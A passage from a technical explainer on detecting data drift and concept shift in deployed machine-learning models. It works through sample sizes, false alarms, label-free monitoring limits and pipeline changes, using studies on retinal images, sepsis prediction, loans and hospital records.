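| 100% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

The kind of change mattered as much as the number of images. With 100 images, the test detected 82% of large shifts and 14% of small ones. It detected one form of label shift, the removal of some examples of one digit or object, only 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% of the time with 10,000.

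A later comparison on medical images favours a different test. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) used 130,486 retinal photographs from patients screened for diabetic eye disease. They simulated shifts in which the new data came from only one subgroup of the original patients or images. No single photograph is then out-of-distribution, which they note makes conventional outlier detectors unsuitable.

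They got the best results from a classifier-based test. It trains a network to tell reference images from recent ones, then checks on held-out images whether the network does better than chance. The test needs images from both periods but no diagnoses. With 500 images for training and 500 for testing, it always detected a shift to lower-quality images or to patients with other eye diseases. Rabanser and colleagues had found that the same kind of test was weak with 100 images or fewer, which is unsurprising because it first has to train a network.

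Tests need far more data to detect a change that is barely visible in the images. When Koch and colleagues changed a dataset from 60% women to all women, the classifier-based test needed 30,000 training images to detect the change 79% of the time. The other two tests, a version of MMD with a learned kernel and the method that Rabanser and colleagues had preferred, did not detect it reliably at any size. Missing this shift would have done little harm, because the diagnostic model was about equally accurate for women and men. By contrast, about 150 images were enough to detect a shift to photographs too poor for doctors to interpret. An OOD detector might have flagged many of those individually.

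Thousands of images can take a long time to collect. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) applied MMD to chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario. In one experiment they gradually increased the proportion of male patients. With 500 X-rays the p-value never fell below 0.1, and with 4,000 it fell below 0.05 only after a 40% increase. They note that a large provider may produce 4,000 new chest X-rays in days, but a smaller one may need months.

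### When a change affects only some users

Averaging over a batch makes small general changes visible, but it also hides changes that affect a small group. Suppose the feature moves by 0.1 standard deviations for only 5% of users. The overall average moves by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 standard deviations, so the formula gives about 247,000 inputs instead of 620. A system with 1,000 inputs a day would take about eight months to collect them. In general, if a share s of users is affected, the number of inputs needed grows by a factor of 1/s², which is 400 here.

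Testing the affected group separately avoids most of this dilution. The operator again needs 620 inputs from that group, which means collecting about 12,400 inputs in total. An operator who does not know which group has changed could test 20 groups, each making up 5% of users, and apply the Bonferroni correction. The correction raises the requirement to about 1,330 inputs per group, or 26,600 in total, which is still less than a month of data.

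The operator can do this only for groups that the records identify. Koch and colleagues note that hospitals often do not measure the attributes that matter, or do not know which ones matter. Their diagnostic model detected between 50% and 79% of cases needing referral, depending on the patient's ethnicity, so a change in the mix of patients could make it miss many more cases. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate medical AI, warns that stable overall figures can hide drift within vulnerable groups.

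Shifts towards a small group are easier to detect than shifts towards a large one, because a batch made up entirely of people from a small group differs more from the reference data. In the retinal data, the classifier-based test needed 100 to 500 training images to always detect a shift to only White, only African or only Asian patients. It needed about 2,000 for a shift to only Latin American patients, who made up 70% of the dataset, and the other two tests failed to detect that shift.

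A change can also be local to one feature. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated monitoring of a dataset with 14 features about people's work and income, then gradually shifted the age feature by up to 20 years. The KS test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days after the shift began, while MMD with default settings almost never did. This makes sense because MMD uses the distance between whole inputs, and the other 13 features also contribute to that distance. The KS test's advantage could reverse if each feature kept its own distribution and only the relationship between features changed, because separate KS tests would then have nothing to detect.

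### Slow drift and rolling references

A shift of 0.1 standard deviations may also build up gradually over a year. Suppose the mean rises by 0.002 standard deviations a week for 50 weeks and the system receives 620 inputs a week. A test that compares the 50th week with the original mean has an 80% chance of detecting the 0.1 shift. If it instead compares each week with the week before, the difference is only 0.002, and the chance of an alarm in any week is about 5.4%, compared with 5% if nothing were changing.

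The week-by-week test uses a rolling reference, which moves forward with the data. It misses slow drift because each slightly changed batch becomes the standard for the next. Rolling references are common. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey, describes a classifier-based detector that by default compares two sliding windows of equal size. *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (2025) uses the KS test to compare each batch of network data with the one before it.

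Rolling references help detect sudden changes, and they stop raising alarms once the data have settled into a new pattern. A fixed reference lets small changes accumulate until they are detectable, but it may keep raising alarms about a harmless change from two years ago. An operator can use both, but running more tests produces more false alarms.

An intensive-care study shows how much can accumulate when nobody updates a model. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, used records from a Boston hospital for 2008 to 2019. They trained a model on patients from 2008–2010 to predict, four hours after admission to intensive care, who would develop sepsis within a week. They then applied it to patients from 2017–2019, with an alert for anyone whose predicted risk exceeded 10%. These are the results per 100 patients,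 of whom about 11 develop sepsis:

| Patients | Sepsis cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |

A model trained on data up to 2016 did better on the 2017–2019 patients, with three missed cases and 29 false alarms. Guo and colleagues did not run a drift detector. They also could not measure how quickly performance declined, because the database gives dates only in three-year groups to protect patients' privacy. If the decline was steady, it amounted to less than one extra false alarm per 100 patients each year, which would have left almost nothing for a month-by-month comparison to detect.

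Sepsis was also the worst of the four outcomes in the study, and other hospitals have seen less change. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) followed models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals and found no significant change in AUROC between years. The match between predicted risks and actual rates shifted for sepsis and delirium, but this did not significantly reduce the models' clinical usefulness. Each model therefore needs to be checked for slow decline, because the passage of time alone does not show that it has occurred.

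### Repeated tests, false alarms and seasons

Each time a monitoring system repeats a test, it risks another false alarm. In *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) calculate that 81 independent tests at the 5% level have a 98.4% chance of at least one false alarm. Tests on overlapping data have correlated results, so the problem is smaller but still serious. In a simulation, they drew 100 values from an unchanging distribution and tested the mean after the 20th value and after each later value. At least one of the 81 tests gave a false alarm in about 23% of simulation runs.

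Testing more features produces more false alarms. Control Tower, the palliative care model, has 126 input features, so testing each one at the 5% level would produce about six false alarms per round even if nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false alarm in a round to 5%, but detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in one feature then takes about 1,760 inputs instead of 620.

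Some popular measures do not use p-values. The population stability index (PSI), common in credit scoring, divides a feature's range into bins and measures how much the share of inputs in each bin has changed. By convention, a value above 0.2 triggers an alarm. When Singh simulated 30 days without drift, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 inputs, on about 12 days with batches of 150, and on almost none with 250 or more. With ten bins, a batch of 50 has only about five inputs per bin, so the shares change a lot by chance.

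Singh's figures for the other tests are less convincing. Thirty independent tests at the 5% level should average 1.5 false alarms, but the paper reports 0.4 or fewer for both KS and MMD. It also says the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but its detailed results show the same counts with and without the correction.

A stricter alarm level reduces false alarms but delays detection. The next table assumes that a system tests a separate batch of 620 inputs each day against a known mean, and that the shift happens suddenly:

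| Alarm level | Average days between false alarms | Average days to detect a shift of 0.1 | Average days to detect a shift of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 1% | 100 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3.6 | 31 |

Reducing false alarms from one every three weeks to one every three years delays detection of the larger shift by two to three days and of the smaller shift by four weeks. The right false alarm rate depends on how much harm the model could do during that delay and how much work each alarm causes.

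Sequential methods handle this trade-off better than repeating an ordinary test. The change point model that Ackerman and colleagues used splits the data so far into "before" and "after" at every possible point and finds the split with the largest difference. It then compares that difference with a threshold that allows for the many tests already run. They tried it on a digit classifier's confidence scores, where a digit missing from the training data appeared halfway through. One version kept false alarms close to the intended 5%, another reached about 10%, and two methods without sequential correction had far higher rates. Detection took longest when the new digit appeared gradually.

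Even a test with the right false alarm rate will flag real changes that happen every year, such as those in winter. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, a paper on monitoring hospital models, recommends control charts, which plot a statistic over time and raise an alarm when it leaves its normal range. The paper distinguishes ordinary variation from variation with a special cause, which staff should investigate. To treat winter changes as ordinary, the operator needs a reference that includes winters, such as data from the same month of the previous year.

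A seasonal reference can also suppress a useful alarm. At the clinic in the influenza example, a test against the autumn data would raise an alarm every winter. Comparing each winter with the previous one would stop those alarms, but a model fitted to the autumn patients would still underestimate the risk that a winter patient with a fever has influenza.

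## When the inputs stay the same and the right answer changes

Larger batches and better reference data help when the inputs change slowly or only a little, but not with pure concept shift, in which the right answers change while the distribution of inputs stays the same. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* explains that researchers usually call a change in P(Y|X) "real drift" and a change in P(X) "virtual drift". Real drift can occur without virtual drift, in which case a monitor that reads only the inputs has nothing to detect.

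### Why more data does not help

Let A be the set of inputs that an OOD detector scores above its threshold. The detector flags a share P(X ∈ A) of the inputs it receives, which depends only on the input distribution P(X). If the correct answers change but P(X) stays the same, the detector flags the same share of inputs as before.

The argument holds for any score computed from X, including Mahalanobis distance, energy, ensemble disagreement and the deployed model's own prediction.

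The same argument also applies to batch tests. Let A now be the set of all batches (X_1, …, X_n) that trigger an alarm. If batches have the same distribution before and after the change, they fall in A equally often, so the test's power equals its false alarm rate. A test with a 5% false alarm rate raises an alarm on 5% of batches after the change, whether n is 100 or 100 million. The argument also covers a monitor that tracks the inputs for months, because its whole history can be treated as one long batch.

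The proof requires whole batches to keep their distribution, not just individual inputs. Suppose a bank receives the same mix of applications over a year as before, but workers from the same factory now tend to apply on the same day. No single application is unusual, but the daily averages vary more, and a test could detect that. The proof also requires the monitor to read only the inputs. An employee who learns from the newspaper that the factory has closed has information that the inputs do not contain.

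### The limit when the inputs change a little

Often P(X) changes slightly at the same time as P(Y|X). The total variation distance then limits what a test can achieve. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set:

TV(P, Q) = max_A |P(A) − Q(A)|

Let P_n be the distribution of batches of n inputs before the change and Q_n their distribution afterwards. The batches that trigger an alarm form one such set A, so:

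power − false alarm rate = Q_n(A) − P_n(A) ≤ TV(P_n, Q_n)

*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026), a preprint on models that rank stocks, gives the same limit in terms of balanced accuracy, the average of a test's power and the share of unchanged batches it correctly leaves unflagged. Balanced accuracy cannot exceed ½(1 + TV). Converting the inputs to scores cannot raise this limit, because two score distributions are never further apart than the input distributions they were computed from.

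The limit depends on n. In the earlier example, where a feature's mean moved by 0.1 standard deviations, the total variation distance for a single input is 0.04, so no OOD detector can flag changed inputs more than four percentage points more often than unchanged ones. For 620 inputs the distance is 0.79, which raises the limit to 79 points. The one-sided test described earlier came close to that, with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, a difference of 75 points. Under pure concept shift the distance is zero for every n.

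Correlated inputs make a small change harder to detect. If the scores have standard deviation σ and an average correlation of ρ, their average over n inputs has a standard deviation of:

σ × √[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

The average of 100 independent inputs, each with standard deviation σ, has a standard deviation of 0.1σ. If each pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.2, that rises to 0.46σ, and adding more inputs can't bring it below 0.45σ. Sanderink points out that stocks in the same market are correlated in this way, so adding stocks to the average soon stops helping.

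Sanderink tried the same kind of pooled uncertainty score in three settings. On 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with corruptions such as blur, it detected the shift with an AUROC of 0.955. When only the photographs' labels changed, the AUROC was exactly 0.500, as the proof implies. On a set of at most 100 US stocks, the score separated the ranking model's bad days from its good ones with an AUROC of about 0.55, while a measure based mainly on how well earlier rankings had matched actual returns reached 0.72. The stock result fits the theory but isn't a strict test of it, because it comes from a historical simulation of one group of companies and the inputs may also have changed.

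### A worked example with three risk bands

Suppose a hospital model sorts 1,000 patients into three bands by their risk of a complication. Staff watch the high band closely and treat the other two as safe. The risk in the middle band then rises from 10% to 30%:

| Band | Patients | Risk before | Complications before | Risk after | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 700 | 2% | 14 | 2% | 14 |
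| Middle | 200 | 10% | 20 | 30% | 60 |
| High | 100 | 40% | 40 | 40% | 40 |

Complications among the patients treated as safe rise from 34 to 74. Every chart of the inputs stays flat, because the patients have the same ages, test results and diagnoses as before. The model's outputs stay flat too, with 200 patients still in the middle band and an average predicted risk of 7.4%, although the actual figure is now 11.4%.

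A team that had the outcomes could still miss the change if it looked only at the model's AUROC. AUROC rises from 0.82 to 0.84 because the middle band now differs more from the low band and the model still ranks the two correctly. But the share of complications that occur in the closely watched band falls from 54% to 35%, so the operating threshold is now in the wrong place.

The outcomes of 50 patients from the middle band would probably reveal the problem, since about 15 of them would have complications instead of the expected five. Inputs alone would not reveal it, even from another million patients.

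### Changing the labels on real loans

In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) ran a similar experiment on 1.37 million loans that the US lender Lending Club made between 2008 and 2018. Solozobov trained a simple model on the 2008 loans and applied four label-free monitors to each later year. Two used the population stability index, one on the features and one on the model's scores. The other two tracked how uncertain and how confident the model's predictions were.

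Solozobov then reversed the recorded outcomes of some loans, switching repaid loans to defaults and defaults to repaid. The share of loans reversed rose from 3% in 2009 to 25% from 2013 onwards. In all ten years, every monitor gave exactly the same reading as with the true outcomes. In another version, Solozobov added noise to three features, with and without reversing some outcomes, and the readings were identical in both runs.

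The result was inevitable because none of the monitors uses the outcomes as input, and Solozobov presents it as a check on the software. The experiment is more informative about what an operator would have seen. Borrowers and lending standards changed so much after 2008 that all four monitors were over their thresholds from 2012 onwards, even with the true outcomes. The operator would have seen the same constant alarm whether or not a quarter of the outcomes had been reversed.

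More sophisticated algorithms have the same limit. In *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) found 61 publications on detecting drift without labels and tested seven of the algorithms on 11 real data streams. Although these algorithms are called concept drift detectors, they detect changes in the inputs. Lukats and colleagues note that they cannot detect a change in P(Y|X) unless the inputs change with it.

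### Changes in something nobody recorded

One common cause is a variable that affects the answer but is missing from the data. If u stands for the possible values of that variable, then:

P(Y|X) = Σ_u P(Y|X, u) × P(u|X)

P(Y|X) can therefore change even if the effect of every variable stays the same. Suppose some patients in the middle band take an over-the-counter painkiller that the hospital does not record. Those who take it have a 45% risk of a complication, and the others have a 5% risk. If 12.5% of the band takes the drug, the overall risk is 10%. If the drug becomes popular and 62.5% take it, the overall risk rises to 30%, even though the drug and the patients' response to it have not changed.

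If the hospital had recorded the drug, the same event would have been covariate shift, and a batch test on a few dozen middle-band patients could have detected it. Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift therefore depends partly on what the record contains. This also applies to the loan applicants in a collapsed industry, because the application form gives their occupation but not the state of the industry.

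*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden variables of this kind are widespread in real tabular data (data in rows and columns). Organisations may leave a variable out because it is hard to collect or privacy rules forbid it. The paper uses this to explain a puzzling result from earlier work on 16 tabular datasets, in which models that used every available feature coped better with new settings than models restricted to features that cause the outcome. Features that do not cause the outcome can still help because they may carry information about the hidden variable.

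### Changes in what the label means

An institution can also change the right answer by changing a rule. Reddy and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which US households receive food stamps. Each state sets its own eligibility rules, so the right answer can differ for identical households in different states. If a state rewrites its rules, the right answer can also change from one year to the next for a household whose circumstances stay the same.

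Medical labels often depend on a chosen cutoff. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) includes a task in which a model predicts whether a child's blood lead level exceeds a reference value set by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). When the CDC lowers that value, some children's labels change from "not elevated" to "elevated" even though the amount of lead in their blood is the same.

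The same problem occurs in content moderation. Suppose a platform has allowed posts that name people accused of a crime, but bans such posts from Monday. A classifier trained on moderators' earlier decisions computes the same features for such a post on Monday as on Sunday, and gives it the same high probability of being acceptable. A batch test comparing the two days finds no shift unless users have already changed what they write. Retraining can go wrong too, because the archive now contains nearly identical posts with opposite labels. Unless the team removes or corrects the old labels, the new classifier will learn a mixture of the two rules.

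### Changes in the facts

The right answer to a question can change because the world has changed. For example, a language model trained before a country's last election may give the previous prime minister's name when asked who the prime minister is. The question has the same wording as before the election, so the model's internal representation of it, its answer and its confidence are all the same as when the answer was right. Asking the question ten times and checking whether the answers agree does not help either, because the model may give the old name every time.

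Adding today's date to the question changes the input, but the date alone does not show which facts have changed. A detector that reacts to the date would flag a question about the boiling point of water as readily as one about the prime minister. If the system first retrieves a current news article, the new prime minister's name becomes part of the input, and the model can use it. As with recording the painkiller, a fact that was outside X is now inside it.

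### How common concept shift is

The best-known measurements come from *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). Liu, Wang and colleagues assembled WhyShift, a collection of tabular datasets, to find out which kinds of shift make models worse. They trained a model on data from one place or period, tested it on data from another, and divided the loss of accuracy into a part due to changes in P(X) and a part due to changes in P(Y|X).

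The division uses a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). It compares the two settings on the inputs that they have in common, by weighting each input x in proportion to:

p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

Here p(x) and q(x) measure how common x is in the original and new settings, so the weight is large only if x is common in both. Suppose a model's error rate is 20% in the original setting and 30% in the new one. With the shared weighting, the error rates are 21% and 28%. The inputs now have the same distribution in both settings, so the method attributes the seven-point difference to the change in P(Y|X) and the other three points to the change in P(X). The calculation needs labels from the new setting, so it can't explain a loss of accuracy until those labels arrive.

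Liu and colleagues found 169 pairs of settings in which accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. They attribute most of the loss to concept shift in the large majority of these pairs, though the paper gives the share as 80% in one place and 87.2% in another. The following examples show how much the split varies:

| Data and change of setting | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to concept shift |
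|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

Nearly all of these comparisons are between places. The only one over time is in the last row, where concept shift explains just 13% of the loss. Most deployed models stay in one place while time passes, so WhyShift is better evidence about moving a model to a new region than about leaving it where it is. Liu and colleagues also looked specifically at large losses. In five common comparisons between demographic groups, they found that the relationship between inputs and answers largely carried over.

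Later work from overlapping groups of researchers extends the finding but has the same limitation. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the revised version of the same paper. Its August 2025 edition covers eight datasets and 172 pairs, and again finds concept shift the most prevalent. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared 7,650 pairs of US states using three census datasets. In one dataset, adjusting their models with 32 labelled examples from the new state improved performance by 1.2 percentage points on average, but by 5.4 points in the 500 pairs with the strongest concept shift. The larger gain is what one would expect if the old relationship between inputs and answers no longer held in those states.

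Gardner and colleagues reached a seemingly different conclusion after testing 19 types of model on 15 tasks in areas such as lending, education and health care. A model's accuracy before the shift and the change in the frequency of each answer together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy afterwards. This seems to suggest label shift, but P(Y) also changes under the other kinds of shift. In the three-band example, concept shift alone raises the share of patients with complications from 7.4% to 11.4%. Gardner and colleagues did not set out to separate the causes, and they say that almost all real shifts are an unknown mixture. They also chose only tasks in which accuracy changed, so their benchmark, like WhyShift, cannot show how often a typical deployed model is exposed to a harmful shift.

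The choice of comparison also affects how large the problem looks. Moving to a different region lowered accuracy by 1.25 points in Gardner and colleagues' income task, while moving from California to Puerto Rico lowered it by more than ten points in WhyShift's.

### Tables and images

Zeng and colleagues state that concept shift is the main kind of shift in tables and covariate shift the main kind in computer vision. Liu and colleagues make a similar argument. A photograph usually contains most of the information needed to label it, and people agree on what it shows, whereas a row in a table leaves out much of what determines the answer. This is plausible, but neither paper measured how much of the loss in image models comes from each kind of shift, so the claim about images rests on reasoning. There is evidence for the claim about tables, at least for shifts between places.

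The reasoning also applies only to some uses of images. A photograph is enough to determine whether it shows a truck, in any city and any year. But whether a patient with a skin lesion will be ill in five years also depends on treatment and other things a photograph doesn't show, and whether a platform allows an image depends on the platform's current rules. Text varies in the same way. A sentence's words determine its grammar, but the answer to a question about the prime minister can change while the wording stays the same. The right answer can change whenever the input doesn't fully determine it, and tables are more likely to leave out something it depends on.

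### When concept shift comes with a visible change

Concept shift rarely happens alone, which is the main argument for label-free monitoring. *Time to Retrain?* (2024), which proposes a detector that uses some labels, explains that label-free methods assume inputs and answers often change together. Reddy and colleagues explain that if a hidden variable affects both X and Y, a change in it can alter P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X) at once. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* therefore counts such mixed changes as detectable, along with changes in the inputs alone.

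The comparisons between places in WhyShift probably involve both kinds of shift. Californians and Puerto Ricans differ in many recorded ways, so a batch test would almost certainly raise an alarm. WhyShift is therefore evidence that concept shift causes much of the performance loss when a model is moved to a new place, but not that the loss would go undetected. The operator may respond to the alarm by correcting only for the visible difference, for example by giving more weight to Californians who resemble Puerto Ricans, which would leave most of the problem in place.

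A visible change can also be much too small to reflect the harm. Suppose the painkiller raises blood pressure slightly, so the model moves 20 of the 700 low-risk patients into the middle band, where the risk is now 30%. The middle band grows from 20% to 22% of patients. A one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate needs about 2,500 patients for an 80% chance of detecting this. By then, patients treated as safe have had about 114 more complications than they would have had before the drug became popular. If the hospital used the old risks to estimate the harm, it would attribute only four extra complications to the larger middle band. The alarm is useful if staff respond by collecting outcomes, but misleading if they use it to judge how serious the problem is.

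Some detectors look for changes where the model is most likely to make mistakes. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) proposed counting the inputs that fall in a classifier's region of uncertainty, near the boundary between its classes. On ten datasets, four of them from cybersecurity, this reliably detected drift with far fewer false alarms than monitoring the features directly. The count usefully ignores harmless changes elsewhere, but it is still computed from the inputs, so it does not change in the original three-band example, where nobody changes band.

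How much a visible change in the inputs helps therefore depends on the cause. When an unrecorded variable changes, it often affects several recorded ones, so a batch test may detect the change. A new moderation rule or a revised medical cutoff can take effect overnight without changing the inputs, although the inputs may change later as people adapt to it or to the model. After an election, more people may ask who the prime minister is, and a batch test could detect the extra questions. But it would also detect them if the prime minister had been re-elected and the model's old answer was still right.

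## When the data format stays the same and the process behind it changes

A new moderation rule changes the right answer directly. A change in the data pipeline, the equipment and software that turn an event into a model's input, can do the same by accident. The patient or borrower hasn't changed, but the model receives a different number, or the same number with a different meaning.

The pipeline's version then acts like an unrecorded variable, so P(Y|X) changes when the version does. Unlike a new rule, a new version usually changes P(X) too, so a monitor that reads the right data can detect the change.

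### From a blood sample to a model input

Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital partly from the blood level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Older troponin tests often gave results in micrograms per litre and could not measure the tiny amounts in most healthy people. High-sensitivity tests can measure much lower levels, and laboratories usually report them in nanograms per litre, a unit a thousand times smaller. A result of 8 therefore indicates severe heart damage in the old units but is normal in the new ones. If the software stores both in a numeric column called "troponin", a model trained on the old results will score healthy patients as if they had had heart attacks. Even after the units are converted, patients who would all have had an undetectable level before will have a range of small values that the model was not trained on.

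Next, the laboratory's software attaches a code to the result. Staff at the Mayo Clinic adopted a new code for troponin that was not in the training data of Control Tower, the palliative care model. Faust and colleagues report that their monitoring platform showed a gradual decrease in troponin tests, as if doctors were ordering fewer. The team traced the decrease to the new code and linked that code to the model's existing troponin feature.

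The result then goes into a database, often alongside similar measurements. In *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers*, Poddar, Marwaha and colleagues (2024) describe finding around ten blood pressure variables for one model. The variables differed in the type of measurement, the patient's position and other details. Two separate systems recorded each patient's location. If an update makes the model read a different blood pressure variable, the new values still look like blood pressures, but they may come from patients who are lying down instead of sitting.

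Software also has to join tables, for example by matching blood results to patients by admission number. Suppose a faulty join gives each patient someone else's blood results. The distribution of every blood test stays the same, so a KS test on each one detects nothing. A test that compares all the features together might detect that some 80-year-olds now appear to have the kidney function of 20-year-olds. But if the join swaps whole records, so that each patient's prediction comes from another patient's complete data, even the joint distribution of the inputs stays the same. The distribution of the outputs doesn't change either, although the predictions are now useless, with an AUROC of about 0.5.

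A model can also fail when software starts filling in blank fields. Suppose 10% of patients have no recorded weight, mostly because they are too ill to stand on a scale. Of these patients, 30% die, compared with 5% of the others. A model can learn that a blank means high risk. If a software update then replaces every blank with a default of 70 kg, the model will estimate these patients' risk at about 5%. The average weight barely moves. A chart would show missing values falling from 10% to zero, which looks like better record-keeping.

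Imputation fills any remaining blank with an estimate, often the patient's previous result. If the laboratory starts to deliver results six hours later than before, the model uses old values for longer, and they look just like new ones. Control Tower's operators accepted a similar risk when they switched to updating patients' scores every four hours. They had planned to update a score whenever a new laboratory result arrived, but this overloaded the computer system.

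Some of a model's inputs are the outputs of another model, such as a frailty score that software calculates from doctors' notes. When another team replaces that second model, the score may keep its name and its scale from 0 to 1 even though a score of 0.6 now describes a healthier patient than before.

### Why schema and range checks pass

Data engineers often protect a pipeline with schema checks, which verify that the expected columns are present and contain the right type of data. Range checks reject impossible values, such as a negative weight. All the changes above can pass both checks because they replace one possible value with another.

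A range check for troponin in micrograms per litre has to accept results from patients with severe heart attacks, so its range might be 0 to 50. Most healthy patients' results in nanograms per litre also fall in that range, so the check would miss the change of units in those results. Lowering the limit to 5 would catch a healthy result of 8 nanograms per litre, but it would also reject genuine results from patients with large heart attacks. A range check is a crude OOD detector with its threshold set so high that it almost never raises a false alarm.

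These checks are useful when a change breaks the format. Control Tower's error log has several examples. In November 2022, a change to the structure of a diagnosis code database broke one of the model's queries, and in April 2023 an unintended change to a data structure caused model errors. Most of the other entries are also obvious failures, such as server restarts and request timeouts. Faust and colleagues compiled the log from emails about errors that staff had noticed, so it gives little idea of how common silent errors are.

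Simple statistics catch more of these changes. Poddar and colleagues logged counts and averages of important features for each batch their system processed. The average troponin result would jump if the unit switched to nanograms, and a count of recorded weights would reveal the new default, but neither would reveal swapped records.

### A switch of laboratory test in Toronto

Several Toronto hospitals changed their laboratory testing during the 2010s, which gave researchers a chance to try a label-free monitor on real changes. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 143,049 patients on general medicine wards at seven hospitals. Every 24 hours, its model estimated each patient's risk of dying in hospital within two weeks. The model used 91 features, including laboratory tests, blood transfusions and imaging reports.

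The monitor applied maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two groups by the similarity of their members, to the model's outputs for reference patients and for newer ones. Subasri and colleagues chose this combination after comparing several others on artificial shifts. They then tested it on historical changes:

| Change | Did the monitor detect a shift? |
|---|---|
| Switch to high-sensitivity troponin, two hospitals | No |
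| Change in the number of BNP tests, one hospital | Yes |
| Change in the number of D-dimer tests, same hospital | Yes |
| COVID-19, patients pooled | No |
| COVID-19, 14-day rolling window | Yes, in April 2020 |

BNP is a hormone that rises in heart failure, and D-dimer is a protein fragment that blood clots release as they break down. One of these changes happened in 2015 and the other in 2018, but the paper is inconsistent about which came first.

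Subasri and colleagues report worse performance after the shifts that the monitor detected, but they do not show that the troponin switch, which it missed, did any harm. The model may have given troponin little weight, or the old and new values may have been similar enough that its outputs barely changed. A monitor that tracks a model's outputs is supposed to ignore such changes. But it would also miss a switch that raised the estimated risk for some patients and lowered it for others while the overall distribution of risks stayed the same.

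After the changes in BNP and D-dimer testing, the model performed worse for some groups of patients. AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with nervous system diseases after the BNP change, and by 0.16 for those with digestive diseases after the D-dimer change. It also fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases. Some estimates are uncertain. For example, the fall of 0.11 for patients with tumours after the D-dimer change has a standard deviation of 0.06. These are also before-and-after comparisons at a single hospital, where other things may have changed at the same time.

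The alarms also don't show why the number of tests changed. Doctors may be ordering fewer tests, which is a real change in care. Or the results may be arriving under a new code, as happened at the Mayo Clinic, which is an error that an engineer can correct.

The COVID-19 result is an example of dilution over time. A single test on all the pandemic patients mixed the most unusual weeks with more ordinary ones and detected no shift. The rolling window detected one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. The window moved forward one day at a time over 18 months, so the monitor ran hundreds of overlapping tests, and some alarms could have occurred by chance. The timing of the April alarm makes it less likely to be false.

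Subasri and colleagues also used the alarms to decide when to retrain the model. This worked better than retraining at fixed intervals, and during the pandemic it worked better than leaving the model unchanged (p = 0.007). The reported AUROC gain over the unchanged model is 0.44, which is hard to believe. Even if the retrained model had reached 0.9, the unchanged one would have scored 0.46, worse than guessing. The finding that retraining helped is more credible than the size of the gain. The result is also likely somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried many settings and reported the best.

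Unlike the monitor, retraining required ground-truth labels. Retraining on the previous 60 days of data worked best, and the researchers chose that period partly to allow for delays in the labels.

Retraining is a sensible response to a pandemic, but not to a missing laboratory code. A model retrained on the incomplete data would learn to work without troponin results, even though the hospital was still measuring troponin. Faust and colleagues therefore advise teams to look for pipeline errors and fix them before considering retraining.

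### Replacing a hospital's record system

The new laboratory code at the Mayo Clinic affected one of Control Tower's features, but replacing a whole record system can affect nearly all of a model's features at once. In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston switched its intensive care record system from CareVue to MetaVision. The code for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045, and every other clinical measurement got a new code.

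To see how models coped, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, used records of 21,877 intensive care stays. The models predicted from a patient's first 24 hours whether the patient would die in intensive care. The researchers retrained each model every year on all the earlier years, then tested it on the next year. They did this once with the raw codes as features and once with the codes grouped by meaning, so that both heart rate codes fed the same feature. The following table shows the largest fall in AUROC from the first test year to any later one:

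| Model | Raw codes | Grouped codes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a network that also models missing values) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

With raw codes, a patient admitted after the switch has an empty column for code 211 and a heart rate in a column that was always empty in the older training data. The imputation software fills the gaps in both columns, so the model still receives a complete set of numbers.

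Most models that used raw codes did not recover quickly, even with yearly retraining. GRU-D began to recover only after about two years of data from the new system. Simplifying the features with principal components analysis worked worse than using the raw codes, and automatically matching the codes' written descriptions helped only some of the models. The best method was to have people who knew what the codes meant sort 181 of them into 68 clinical concepts.

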